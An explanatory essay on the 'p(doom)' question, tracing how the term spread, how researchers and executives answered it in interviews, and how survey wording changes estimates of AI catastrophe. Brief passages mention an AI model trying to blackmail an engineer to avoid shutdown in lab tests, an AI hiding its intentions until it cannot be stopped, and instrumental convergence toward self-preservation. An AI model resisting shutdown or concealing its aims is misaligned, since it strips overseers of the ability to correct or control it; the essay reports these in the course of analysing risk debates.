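Survey results of this kind may have accustomed people to the idea of putting a percentage on the chance of extinction, but the results are hard to repeat accurately. To pass on the claim in "The AI Dilemma", a person has to remember that half is a share of researchers and 10% is the lowest chance those researchers gave. Someone's p(doom) is a single number attributed to a named person, which makes it easier to remember and quote.

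The surveys came before the p(doom) question caught on, but it is difficult to show that they helped it spread. People had been publishing percentages for much longer. In 2003, Rees put the chance that civilisation would collapse at 50%. Ord's book *The Precipice*, which the *Guardian* covered in April 2020, put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the next century. Neither estimate made the question popular. The surveys could have made the question unnecessary by giving readers the answers of several hundred experts, but readers couldn't learn from them what Hinton or the head of Anthropic personally thought.

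### Belonging

Asking the p(doom) question shows that you know the jargon, and answering it at once shows that you have thought about the subject before. In December 2023, Business Insider described p(doom) as a term "to signal your opinion". In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King calls it a shibboleth, a word that members of a group use to recognise one another. He says that many people had begun to use a high p(doom) to show which side they were on, and that those worried about AI celebrated whenever a powerful person used the term. He also recalls a Twitter post, which he could not find again, joking that too low a number could now get you barred from the effective altruists' "cuddle pile".

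If people ask for a p(doom) to find out where somebody stands, it matters little whether an answer of 20% refers to extinction or to a loss of control. This would explain why they kept asking a question whose answers were so hard to compare. The evidence is mostly King's own experience. He describes his post as "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter.

One of King's commenters thought he had picked the wrong shibboleth, because believing that AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone already marks people out far more clearly than jargon could. King replied that people often react to familiar phrases more than to the ideas behind them. He gave the example of drug legalisation, which he said Republicans accept when someone frames it in right-wing terms. His reply is a reason to think the wording matters, but it does not favour p(doom) over "x-risk", which is at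 least as obscure to outsiders and would have worked equally well as a badge.

Signalling also works best while few people know the signal, so it explains the term's use at parties better than its arrival in newspapers. A columnist can write about a group's habits without belonging to it. Less than four weeks after Roose's column, King was already complaining in his post that outsiders found the term an easy target for derision.

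### Promotion and repetition

Campaigners did little to promote the expression in 2023, when they mostly warned people in plain English. They made more deliberate efforts later. Shapira's podcast Doom Debates, which began in 2024, routinely asked guests for their number, and the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book collects experts' answers. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, also studied what changes people's minds. It asked people to rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10 before and after they saw media items, and it used another measure called "Human Extinction Percentage".

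This work may have helped keep some people discussing the question while the public paid little attention. By the campaigners' own account, it reached few people who were not already interested. Soares said in September 2026 that the message "never broke containment until now", according to Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*. Roher said in the same article that he had expected his documentary, released in March, to have a bigger impact. More friends and relatives began calling to ask his opinion only in the week Coxon resigned.

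AI companies had their own reasons to talk about the danger. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* argues that executives' warnings were excellent marketing, because they implied that the product was enormously powerful, and that the warnings also helped with lobbying. The same executives later switched to warning about Chinese AI. These motives may account for some of the alarm in 2023, but they are a weak explanation for the spread of p(doom), because an executive can boast of a dangerous product without giving a probability.

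Repetition by the press probably did more to spread the question than any campaign. Roose's column led to the explainers in Business Insider and Fast Company, and then to articles in other languages. The Greek site Madata credits another Greek site, quotes the *New York Times* on strangers asking Roose for his p(doom) at two technology events, and explains the scale much as Business Insider did, including the example of Christiano. A Greek reader could have concluded that the whole technology world was talking about p(doom), although most of the evidence came from one American journalist.

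This pattern fits a theory that Lichtenberg applies to the reaction to Coxon. In an availability cascade, as the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call it, people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Research on such cascades finds that nearly arbitrary events can set them off, such as which accounts share a post first. P(doom) may therefore owe part of its success to luck. Another short phrase for the same number might have done just as well if a columnist at a large newspaper had heard it at two technology events that year.

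## How did people answer it in interviews?

Interviewers who asked about p(doom) usually wanted one number, but many guests didn't give one. Some gave a wide range, some would say only that the risk was above zero, and Yann LeCun compared it to the risk from an asteroid. Guests who did name a figure often added that nobody should rely on it.

### Bengio's 20%

Bengio's answer of July 2023 is unusual because he gave some of his working. ABC News reported that he had reached his figure of about 20% from several inputs, and named two of them. He saw a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. He also thought it more than 50% likely that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. If he meant that this was the chance once human-level AI exists, the chance of both things happening is:

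50% × (more than 50%) = more than 25%

That is higher than the answer he gave. He may have used another factor that ABC didn't print, such as the chance that an attack on humanity fails. To bring the total down to 20%, an attack would have to end in catastrophe 80% of the time if it was exactly 50% likely, or two-thirds of the time if it was 60% likely. Or he may have been speaking loosely, since his words were "around, like, 20 per cent".

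Bengio's partial working is still useful because someone who thinks human-level AI is much further off can replace his 50% with a lower number and keep the rest. It also helps readers predict how he would react to news. If all the risk he counted depends on human-level AI arriving within the decade, his 20% should rise to 40% when it arrives.

Bengio sounded less comfortable with numbers that autumn, when the journalist Garrison Lovely asked him about critics who called the risk speculative. In Lovely's transcript, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, he replied that people had to speculate about things that had never happened. He said climate scientists can run models, but he could not simulate human behaviour and future research, so it was "hard to be quantitative about these things". He didn't know whether losing out to a new species of machine would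 mean extinction, and he wanted regulation as a kind of insurance.

In October 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Bengio as saying that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of a lesser catastrophe such as the destruction of democracies, was "not acceptable". The 1% was a limit on what he would tolerate, so it doesn't mean that his estimate had fallen from 20%. In January 2026, he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his latest research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest safety risks. That phrase is too vague to give a new estimate, since it could describe a fall from 20% to either 15% or 2%.

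### Leike's 10–90%

In July 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI announced its project to align superintelligence, the project's co-leader Jan Leike went on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked him, "Would you venture to say what your p(doom) is", and whether it had gone up or down in the past year. Wiblin explained the term as the probability of "a very bad outcome from AI", which is broader than extinction.

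Leike said he didn't think the question was very useful. He said his answer would depend more on his mood than on "any actual property of the world", and that an accurate figure would have to account for a huge number of possible futures. He thought it was more important to ask how people could improve the odds. He never said whether his estimate had risen or fallen.

Wiblin then volunteered that he had not tried hard to pin down his own number, but guessed it was between 10% and 90%. He said a risk in that range made the work extremely important but still left hope, and that a more exact figure would hardly affect what he did from day to day. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too."

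Lists of p(doom)s therefore attribute to Leike a range that Wiblin proposed. It has the same endpoints as Karnofsky's August 2022 range, which Wiblin didn't mention but may have had in mind.

People sometimes give a range as wide as 10–90% to politely avoid answering, but the rest of the interview gives a better idea of what Leike thought. Immediately after accepting Wiblin's range, he called alignment tractable and said his team's approach was "pretty likely going to work". He later described ways in which things could go badly even if alignment succeeded. For example, corporations might use obedient AI systems to maximise their profits, and ordinary people could "fall by the wayside" although nobody involved wanted that. His optimism about the technical problem might suggest a p(doom) in the lower half of the range, but it isn't enough for an estimate, which also depends on how likely he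 thought such outcomes were.

Leike now works on alignment at Anthropic, and lists still show his 2023 range. Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann gave 0–10% on *Lenny's Podcast* in July 2025, which overlaps with Leike's range only at 10%.

### Above zero

In February 2024, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would say only that the risk was above zero and "worth researching really carefully". Sam Altman answered similarly on the podcast *MD Meets* in October 2025, calling the risk "big enough to take seriously".

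"Above zero" rules out almost nothing, because 0.001% and 99% are both above zero. Hassabis and Altman told listeners more by describing how people ought to respond to the risk, though without estimating its probability. But people can agree on such an answer and still disagree about much else. Bengio, for example, also thought the risk was big enough to take seriously, and he wanted to slow the technology down.

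Altman spoke more strongly after Coxon's resignation. In an hour-long interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief on 11 September 2026, he said that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop AI development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). The article gives p(doom) figures for Musk and Amodei but none for Altman.

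His two statements are hard to reconcile. If the risk is above zero and OpenAI's work adds to it, building AI is already a gamble with humanity, and by his own standard he should stop. He may have meant that no *serious* gamble was acceptable, or that he expected to make the technology safe before it became dangerous. Either reading depends on how large he thinks the risk is, which people would have known if he had given a p(doom).

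### Comparisons

In his best-known answer, given by April 2024, LeCun said that AI was less likely to wipe people out than an asteroid. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, still prints the remark next to his name in its *List of p(doom) values*. Other lists give his answer as "less than 0.01%", which fits the remark but doesn't follow from it. Asteroids big enough to cause a mass extinction hit the Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, so the risk is about one in a million per century, a hundred times lower than 0.01%.

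LeCun had since switched to calling doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, the remark in Scribner's guide of September 2026. This is a much weaker claim than his earlier comparison with an asteroid. Someone who puts the chance of nuclear holocaust at 10% and of AI doom at 1% could agree with it, although that 1% is ten thousand times the asteroid risk. The new remark doesn't contradict the old one, so LeCun had not necessarily become more worried.

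The software engineer Grady Booch chose an even more remote event. He said in December 2023 that his p(doom) was the probability that all the oxygen in his room would spontaneously move to a corner and suffocate him. Physics allows this, but nobody should expect to see it in the lifetime of the universe. His answer was effectively zero, expressed in a way that suits people who consider it naive to give anything a probability of exactly zero.

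Comparing the risk to that from asteroids or nuclear war helps people who have no feel for small probabilities. It also conveys contempt for the question, which "one in a million" would not. But listeners can turn the comparison into a number only if they know the other risk, and people's estimates of that differ too.

### Yampolskiy's nines

Roman Yampolskiy's published estimates for the next hundred years range from 99.9% to 99.999999%. Scribner listed his estimate as 99.99% in September 2026, which is within that range, so there is no sign that he has softened his view.

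At the low end of Yampolskiy's range, 99.9%, humanity has one chance in a thousand of avoiding catastrophe, while at the high end, 99.999999%, it has one in a hundred million, which is 100,000 times smaller. On the log-odds scale that Yudkowsky proposed in 2022, the two ends are almost 17 bits apart, more than twice the distance between a 1% and a 50% chance of survival.

Even someone who finds his argument about control convincing should allow for a mistake in it. Suppose the chance of a mistake is one in a thousand, and that humanity would have even odds of surviving if there were one. Then p(doom) can't exceed 99.95%. Governments might also prevent anyone from building such a machine. To justify 99.999999%, a person would have to be almost perfectly certain about politics as well as computer science.

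Hinton once said in a talk that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of doom. *If Anyone Builds It*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, corrects him in a note: "five nines would constitute an insane degree of confidence". Lists of p(doom) estimates put Yudkowsky's at above 95%.

### Pichai and Fridman

When Lex Fridman raised p(doom) with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, in June 2025, Pichai gave no percentage. He considered the underlying risk high but was optimistic, arguing that humanity would increasingly unite to deal with the danger as it became more serious. Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10%.

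Pichai had moved from the size of the risk to how people would react to it, which avoided the question but was still relevant to it. Someone who believes that AI would probably destroy humanity if people did nothing, but that people will almost certainly do something, would have a low p(doom). The argument assumes that people will recognise the danger early enough to act, and that competing companies, including Google, will be willing to stop. It is weakest if an AI hides its intentions until it can no longer be stopped.

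In his interview with Fridman, Pichai called the risk high but described himself as an optimist, so people on either side of the debate could quote him. Lists of p(doom) estimates later included Fridman's own estimate of 10%, citing the interview.

### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton has answered the question more often than almost anyone of his standing. His most informative answer came in a Q&A that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, released in June 2024. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as saying that he "actually" thinks the risk of the existential threat is "more than 50 percent." He also gave a figure of 10–20%, which took into account the views of others, many of whom thought the danger was smaller.

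Forecasters would call the figure above 50% his independent impression, meaning what he would believe from his own reasoning alone. The 10–20% is his all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to what others think. The two can differ without being inconsistent. As an invented example, suppose a scientist's own reasoning leads her to 55%, while three colleagues say 1%, 5% and 20%. If she weights all four opinions equally, a plain average gives about 20%. If she instead averages the odds, by multiplying the four odds together and taking the fourth root, the result is equivalent to a probability of about 10%.

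There is a good case for this kind of modesty. LeCun knows as much about neural networks as Hinton does and thinks the danger is tiny. Unless Hinton has reason to trust his judgement more than LeCun's, he should count the disagreement as evidence that he might be wrong.

But the adjusted figure is a poor guide for combining several experts' views. Hinton's 10–20% is already lower because of LeCun's optimism, so anyone who averages it with LeCun's figure counts LeCun twice. A listener would do better to collect independent impressions and average them once. The adjustment also relies on Hinton knowing what other people think, and in the same talk he overstated Yudkowsky's confidence. When someone averages five people's odds, changing one estimate from 95% to 99.999% multiplies the group's odds more than fivefold.

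Interviewers since then have mostly heard the lower figure.

| When | What Hinton was estimating | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Existential threat, by his own reasoning | More than 50% |
| June 2024 | Existential threat, after weighing other people's opinions | 10–20% |
| April 2025 | AI becomes much smarter than people and takes control | "Sort of" 10–20% |
| Mid-2025 or later | Catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years | 20% |
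| August 2026 | P(doom), as Scribner reported it | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | 10% is not unreasonable |

Hinton gave his April 2025 answer in a broadcast interview. According to Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he first said that the probability of a takeover was very likely above 1% and below 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on that. At least two, LeCun and Yampolskiy, would disagree. Hinton then narrowed the range to 10–20% and said he was in the "unfortunate position" of agreeing with Elon Musk.

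Hinton gave the 20-year estimate at a conference session, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, and added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". The session must have taken place in May 2025 or later, because he discussed tests in which a language model tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off, and Anthropic first reported such behaviour that month.

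Some of these estimates agree surprisingly well for gut feelings. A 10% risk in each of two decades makes a 19% risk over twenty years, close to the 20% he gave at the conference, though catastrophic harm is a broader outcome than the death of all humans. The 10–20% without a deadline fits less well, because a 20% risk over the next twenty years would already reach the top of that range and leave no risk for later years.

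PauseAI also records, without dates, an early answer of 10% from Hinton and his answer of "Kinda 50-50" on whether humanity will have a good outcome. The second answer is compatible with a p(doom) much lower than 50%, because a future can fail to be good without being an existential catastrophe.

Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", which applies to his own estimate of 10–20% too. He did not withdraw it, and a month later he endorsed Hubinger's 10% on *Newsnight*. He seems to have firmly believed that the risk was far above one in a million, but thought his guess was too rough to distinguish 10% from 20%. That would explain why he kept giving numbers while telling people not to trust them.

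His public figure has hardly changed since 2024, although AI systems have improved greatly. He may have expected the improvement, or he may have been repeating an answer he had already settled on. To find out, an interviewer would have to ask again for his independent impression and compare it with the "more than 50 percent" of 2024.

### Amodei's 25%

In 2023 Dario Amodei gave a p(doom) of 10 to 25%, which is one of the most widely repeated estimates. In September 2025 Axios reported that he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

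It is unclear whether Amodei had changed his mind. The new figure is the top of the old range, so he could have given it in 2023 without contradicting himself. Someone who took the middle of that range, 17% or 18%, as his earlier estimate would see an increase of about seven points. The outcome is also vague, because things could go really, really badly without ending humanity's prospects for good, and he may have included such cases.

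A year later, in September 2026, Scribner and Shontell both still gave Amodei's p(doom) as the old figure of 10% to 25%. Neither mentioned that he had since said 25%, so readers could not tell that his estimate might have risen.

### *Doom Debates*

Most interviewers ask the p(doom) question once and move on. Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates* has a separate segment for it, and guests often spend five minutes or more on their answer. Several figures that now appear in lists of p(doom) estimates come from the show, including 85% from both the researcher Andrew Critch (November 2024) and the computer scientist David Duvenaud (April 2025), and 12% from Vitalik Buterin (August 2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

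Guests expect the question. In the transcript Shapira published in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, he asks Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, whether he is ready for "the number one question". Vardi says the question himself, "What's your P(Doom)?", before Shapira formally asks it.

Vardi replied that p(doom) was not well defined, because there could be many different dooms. He preferred to ask whether humanity would still be here in a thousand years. He said the economy had grown by roughly 2.1% a year since the Industrial Revolution. If that continued for a thousand years, the economy would be about a billion times larger, and everyone would be a billionaire even with a hundred billion people alive. Vardi said the Earth could not sustain that. His argument is that civilisation can't continue on its present course for a thousand years, whatever happens with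 AI, so it would be misleading to list his answer as either a high or a low p(doom).

Shapira kept asking during the hour-long conversation, and Vardi's view of AI became clearer. He worried that automation would leave people without jobs or purpose, and he thought this likely enough to campaign against. He said he could not rule out that machines would decide to do away with humans, but he called it "very unlikely" and said people would have to be "incredible idiots" to let it happen. Shapira also asked why, in that case, he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

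Shapira structures his follow-up questions as what he calls the Doom Train. Each stop is a reason not to expect doom, and the guest says where they would get off. Two people who both give 5% may get off at different stops, one because they doubt that AI will become much smarter than people and the other because they think it will be easy to control. A percentage alone doesn't show this kind of difference, which also exists between Dana and Emil.

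Shapira has also put the question to guests who are not experts. In the second half of 2026 he interviewed Sophie and Jess, two Hollywood producers who host a podcast about AI, and asked each of them separately. Later he asked whether they were more afraid of rogue AI or of people misusing it, and what humanity's autopsy would say. Sophie expected that people would die but not that AI would "wipe us out". People would disagree about whether that amounts to a p(doom) near zero or a high one.

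Follow-up questions can change an interviewee's answer as well as explain it. In February 2026 the political streamer Destiny raised his p(doom) by the end of his episode, and lists now show him at 5%. A good argument may have persuaded him, but so may spending an hour with a host who thinks doom is likely, on a show named after it. Readers can't tell from a transcript how much each influenced him.

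### What the setting does

Some guests make up their answers on the spot. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for "the probability of Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100". Speaking "off the top of my head", she said "like 20 percent or something". The question specified a date, but it asked about her own death rather than a wider catastrophe. She could die in an AI-related disaster that most people survive, or die of old age before a catastrophe in 2090. With time to prepare, she might have objected to the wording or given separate figures for the two.

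Vardi, who knew the question in advance, objected to the wording. Hinton has had years to prepare, and his answers still vary in what they measure. Preparation seems to help guests decide how to answer, but it doesn't give them evidence for choosing one number over another.

The host can also influence the number. In the Leike transcript, Wiblin named a range first and Leike accepted it in his next sentence. The transcript doesn't show whether Leike would otherwise have said something different. He had just explained why he disliked giving a figure, and he may have accepted the range because it let him move on. Pichai gave no number even after Fridman mentioned 10%. Psychologists call the influence of a number someone has just heard anchoring, and experiments can test for it in ways that a single conversation can't.

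Earlier answers create a different kind of pressure, because once someone has stated a figure publicly, any change to it becomes a story and people may ask them to explain it. On the prediction market *P(Doom) - Yoshua Bengio*, people bet play money on the next figure Bengio will state. Its rules include his 20% from 2023 and a warning that the term has no standard definition. At one point the bettors expected him to say 40%. When Bengio announced in 2026 that he had become much more optimistic, he described the change in words rather than as a number. Words are harder to hold against a person later, but there is no evidence that this was his reason. Some people announce large changes freely. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) had risen from about 20% to above 80% in two years.

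The answers heard in interviews depend heavily on who gets invited. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bardoonii, who had collected answers from AI safety podcasts, conceded that these shows favour people who already take alignment seriously. Sceptics such as LeCun and Ng seldom appear on them or give a number when they do, so the average podcast answer would be higher than the average among AI researchers in general.

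Employers are the most obvious source of bias, but their influence is among the hardest to demonstrate. Altman, Hassabis and Pichai, who run three of the most important AI organisations, all avoided giving a percentage. If they had given a high one, people would have asked why they were still building the technology. Zero would have been awkward for Altman and Hassabis, who had both signed the statement on extinction. "Above zero" avoids both problems, but an honest person with no idea of the number might also say it.

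Amodei had the same incentives but still named a figure, as did Krakovna and Hubinger while they worked for AI companies. Leike had a different motive, because he was recruiting for his team when he spoke to Wiblin, and few researchers would want to join a project whose leader thought it was either hopeless or unnecessary. His answer of 10–90% suited that purpose, but many other answers would have too.

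Better evidence would come from people who answered both before and after changing jobs. The nearest example is Daisy McGregor, who told the Sydney conference that her p(doom) had fallen since her time in government. But she described both estimates after joining Anthropic, and she had a reason for the change that was unrelated to her job.

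## How much does the wording of the question change the number?

A podcast listener can't tell how much the host's wording affected a guest's answer, but survey researchers can measure the effect by randomly assigning different wordings to similar people. Rewording a question about extinction has changed the average answer among published AI researchers by a few percentage points. In one study of college graduates, changing the scale and the examples shown with it changed answers by a factor of almost a million.

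### Three wordings for 2,778 researchers

AI Impacts, the project that summarised Kruel's interviews, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, its leader, Katja Grace, and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers to three versions of a question about catastrophe. Each participant saw one version, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the causes and deadlines differed.

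| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers about losing control are too high to be consistent with the others. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Each participant saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. But random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and the gap between the means, 16.2% for AI advances in general and 19.4% for losing control, is about 2.7 times its standard error, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The smaller 2022 survey showed the same pattern, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%. Naming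 a specific cause may make a catastrophe easier to imagine.

The 100-year deadline made little difference. Participants may have expected nearly all the risk to fall within a century, or may have mostly ignored the deadline. A ten-year deadline might have lowered the answers more, but Grace and her colleagues didn't try one.

On the 100-year question, the mean was almost three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If ten people answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 14.4%, the same as in the survey. If the highest answer were 7% instead of 70%, the mean would fall to 8.1% and the median would stay the same. A journalist who writes that researchers put the risk at 5% is therefore reporting the median answer. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called 5%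 the "mean prediction", which understates the mean by about two-thirds.

Nearly all the participants also answered a fourth question. It told them to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, even though the question assumed very capable AI. Perhaps people give less to catastrophe when they have to take each point away from some other future. Some may also have thought that humanity could lose its power without the result being extremely bad.

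In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Grace argues that the finding is robust because all four questions had a median of 5% or 10%. Grace describes the medians fairly, but the means are weaker support for the claim because the highest is more than twice the lowest.

### The critics

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required people to assume machines would surpass humans at everything. The three extinction questions don't contain that assumption, though, and the question that does produced the lowest mean.

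Dietterich's broader complaint, about the survey's focus on how much people should worry, is harder to answer because all four questions mention extinction, so comparing them can't show how mentioning it affects the answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when the question was open. This suggests that few researchers would have raised the subject themselves, but it doesn't refute AI Impacts, because someone can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation.

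Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, or what the AI could do and when. But more detail does not necessarily lower the answers. The version of the question about losing control comes closest to specifying a mechanism, and it had the highest median and mean.

Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do work. She guessed that busy people would drop out, leaving junior researchers and those who wanted to be heard. Grace told Scientific American that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern. She later replied that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress",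 and that about 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. Participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines had the same 5% median as everyone else.

That last result is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the median. It doesn't refute Mitchell's point, because a senior researcher may delete the email for reasons unrelated to interest in AI risk. Nobody knows what the roughly 85% of people contacted who never answered would have said.

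### The 2024 survey and round numbers

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next round, which took place in December 2024, though the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the median answer to the first wording in the table doubled to 10%, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean across all three wordings was 18.2%, from 1,489 answers. Just over half of the participants gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

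People asked for a percentage tend to say 5 or 10 and seldom 7 or 8, which can explain how a median doubles while the mean barely moves. Suppose 49% of a group say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, with many at exactly 5%. The median is 5%. If two people in every hundred move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, but the mean rises by only 0.1 percentage points. The real mean rose by more than that, so opinion may well have shifted, but "researchers' fear of extinction doubles" would be a poor summary.

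The response rate had also fallen, from 15% to 10%, so some of the rise may come from a change in who answered. The two-point rise in the mean is smaller than the roughly three-point difference that rewording the question made in 2023. Anyone who compared one year's answers about AI advances with another year's answers about losing control could mistake the effect of the wording for a trend.

Because so many people say exactly 10%, it also matters whether a report counts answers of "at least 10%" or "more than 10%". Grace and her colleagues wrote that between 41.2% and 51.4% of participants in the 2023 survey, depending on the wording, gave a "greater than 10%" chance, and IFLScience quoted that sentence. Their chart counts answers of 10% or higher, and the chart must be right. The 51.4% can only come from the question about losing control, since the other medians were 5%. The median for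 that question was exactly 10%, so no more than half of participants could have answered above 10%.

Wording had a far larger effect on dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close, and the researchers aren't sure why they differ by 56 years. The difference matters for any p(doom) with a deadline, because machines that arrive in 2042 leave much more of the century for things to go wrong than machines that arrive in 2098.

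### Percentages and "1 in X"

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and practised forecasters estimated the risks from various threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. In related work, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk from AI in two different ways, and the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and one in 20 million.

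In the version that produced the low answers, according to AI Impacts, participants first saw the odds of some rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. They then gave their own estimate in the form "1 in X".

The choice of scale matters most for small probabilities. Someone who thinks in whole percentages can't express anything between 0% and 1%, although one in a hundred and one in a hundred million are very different risks. Writing the second as a percentage means typing 0.000001 and counting the zeros. Sceptics will find "1 in X" more convenient, because adding a zero makes the risk ten times smaller. Pessimists will prefer percentages, since 70% becomes "1 in 1.43" and a person who sticks to whole numbers for X can't express anything between 50% and 100%.

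But the new scale came with examples. The lightning example gave people something to compare extinction with and showed them that a number like 300,000 was normal to write. Separating the effects of the scale and the examples would take four groups: percentages with and without the examples, and "1 in X" with and without them.

Grace doubts that the result undermines her own survey. She argues that a researcher whose true estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt they had to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. And if 5% really meant less than 1%, it would be hard to interpret the many answers of 10% or 50%. These are good arguments against reading the 5% median as a rounding error, but they are weaker against the possibility that some people say "5%" to mean "small, but worth mentioning", without having compared the risk with other small risks.

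Grace also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about superhuman machines give similar or somewhat higher figures than those who haven't. If comparing extinction with lightning naturally lowered people's estimates, one would expect long reflection to lower them too. But people who decide early that the danger is negligible have little reason to keep thinking about it. Grace adds that she knows of only one observation of the effect, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate.

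### Fifty-fifty and anchoring

In 1999 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin drew attention to people who answer "50%" when they mean "I don't know". In ordinary speech, "fifty-fifty" often means that the speaker has no idea which way something will go. A forecaster who hears 50% will take it to mean that doom is as likely as heads on a fair coin, and will find that very frightening.

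A modest number of people who answer 50% only because they have no idea can distort a mean. Suppose one in ten of the researchers whose answers averaged 16.2% had done this. Without them, the mean would be about 12.4%, while the median would change much less.

Undecided people may find it even easier to pick the middle when the answers are ranges. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that an argument for explosive technological progress was broadly correct, and each time the median answer fell in the middle range, 41–60%. Opinion may have been stable, but the result would be the same if many people chose the middle because they couldn't decide.

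*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard University event, also asked people to pick a range. It adapted AI Impacts' first wording and added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. The study lists several likely reasons for the difference, including the format, the added word, two years of progress in AI and the audience's choice to attend. The comparison can't separate their effects because they all changed together, but a talk on AI risk probably attracts people who already worry about it.

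The same doubt applies to a 50% given in an interview. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. A reader who sees only the comparison can't tell whether he had weighed the two outcomes and found them equally likely.

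Anchoring can happen even when the number someone has just heard is irrelevant. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. The range Wiblin offered Leike was much more relevant to the question he was asking.

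A widely reported survey result could also anchor later answers. In January 2024, headlines reported that researchers put the risk at 5%, and AI Impacts surveyed researchers again eleven months later. The median rose to 10%, whereas it would probably have stayed at 5% if many of them had repeated the published figure.

### What experts take "doom" to mean

AI Impacts did not use the term p(doom) in these questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, but Field did not ask them for a p(doom) or what they would count as doom.

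Wording also affects how worried the participants appear. Of the participants, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those percentages add up to 120, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two opinions are compatible because a risk can be both exaggerated and serious. But a reporter who quoted only one of the statements could make the same experts look either alarmed or dismissive.

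Field found that experts tended to hold one of two outlooks. Some see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and others expect advanced systems to behave more like agents with drives of their own. The two groups may well imagine different events when someone says "doom". Asked about misconceptions, one participant said the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically, and another pointed to slow damage to society from fake news and inequality. The survey also suggests that many experts would answer the p(doom) question without knowing a central argument behind it. About 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that self-preservation would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

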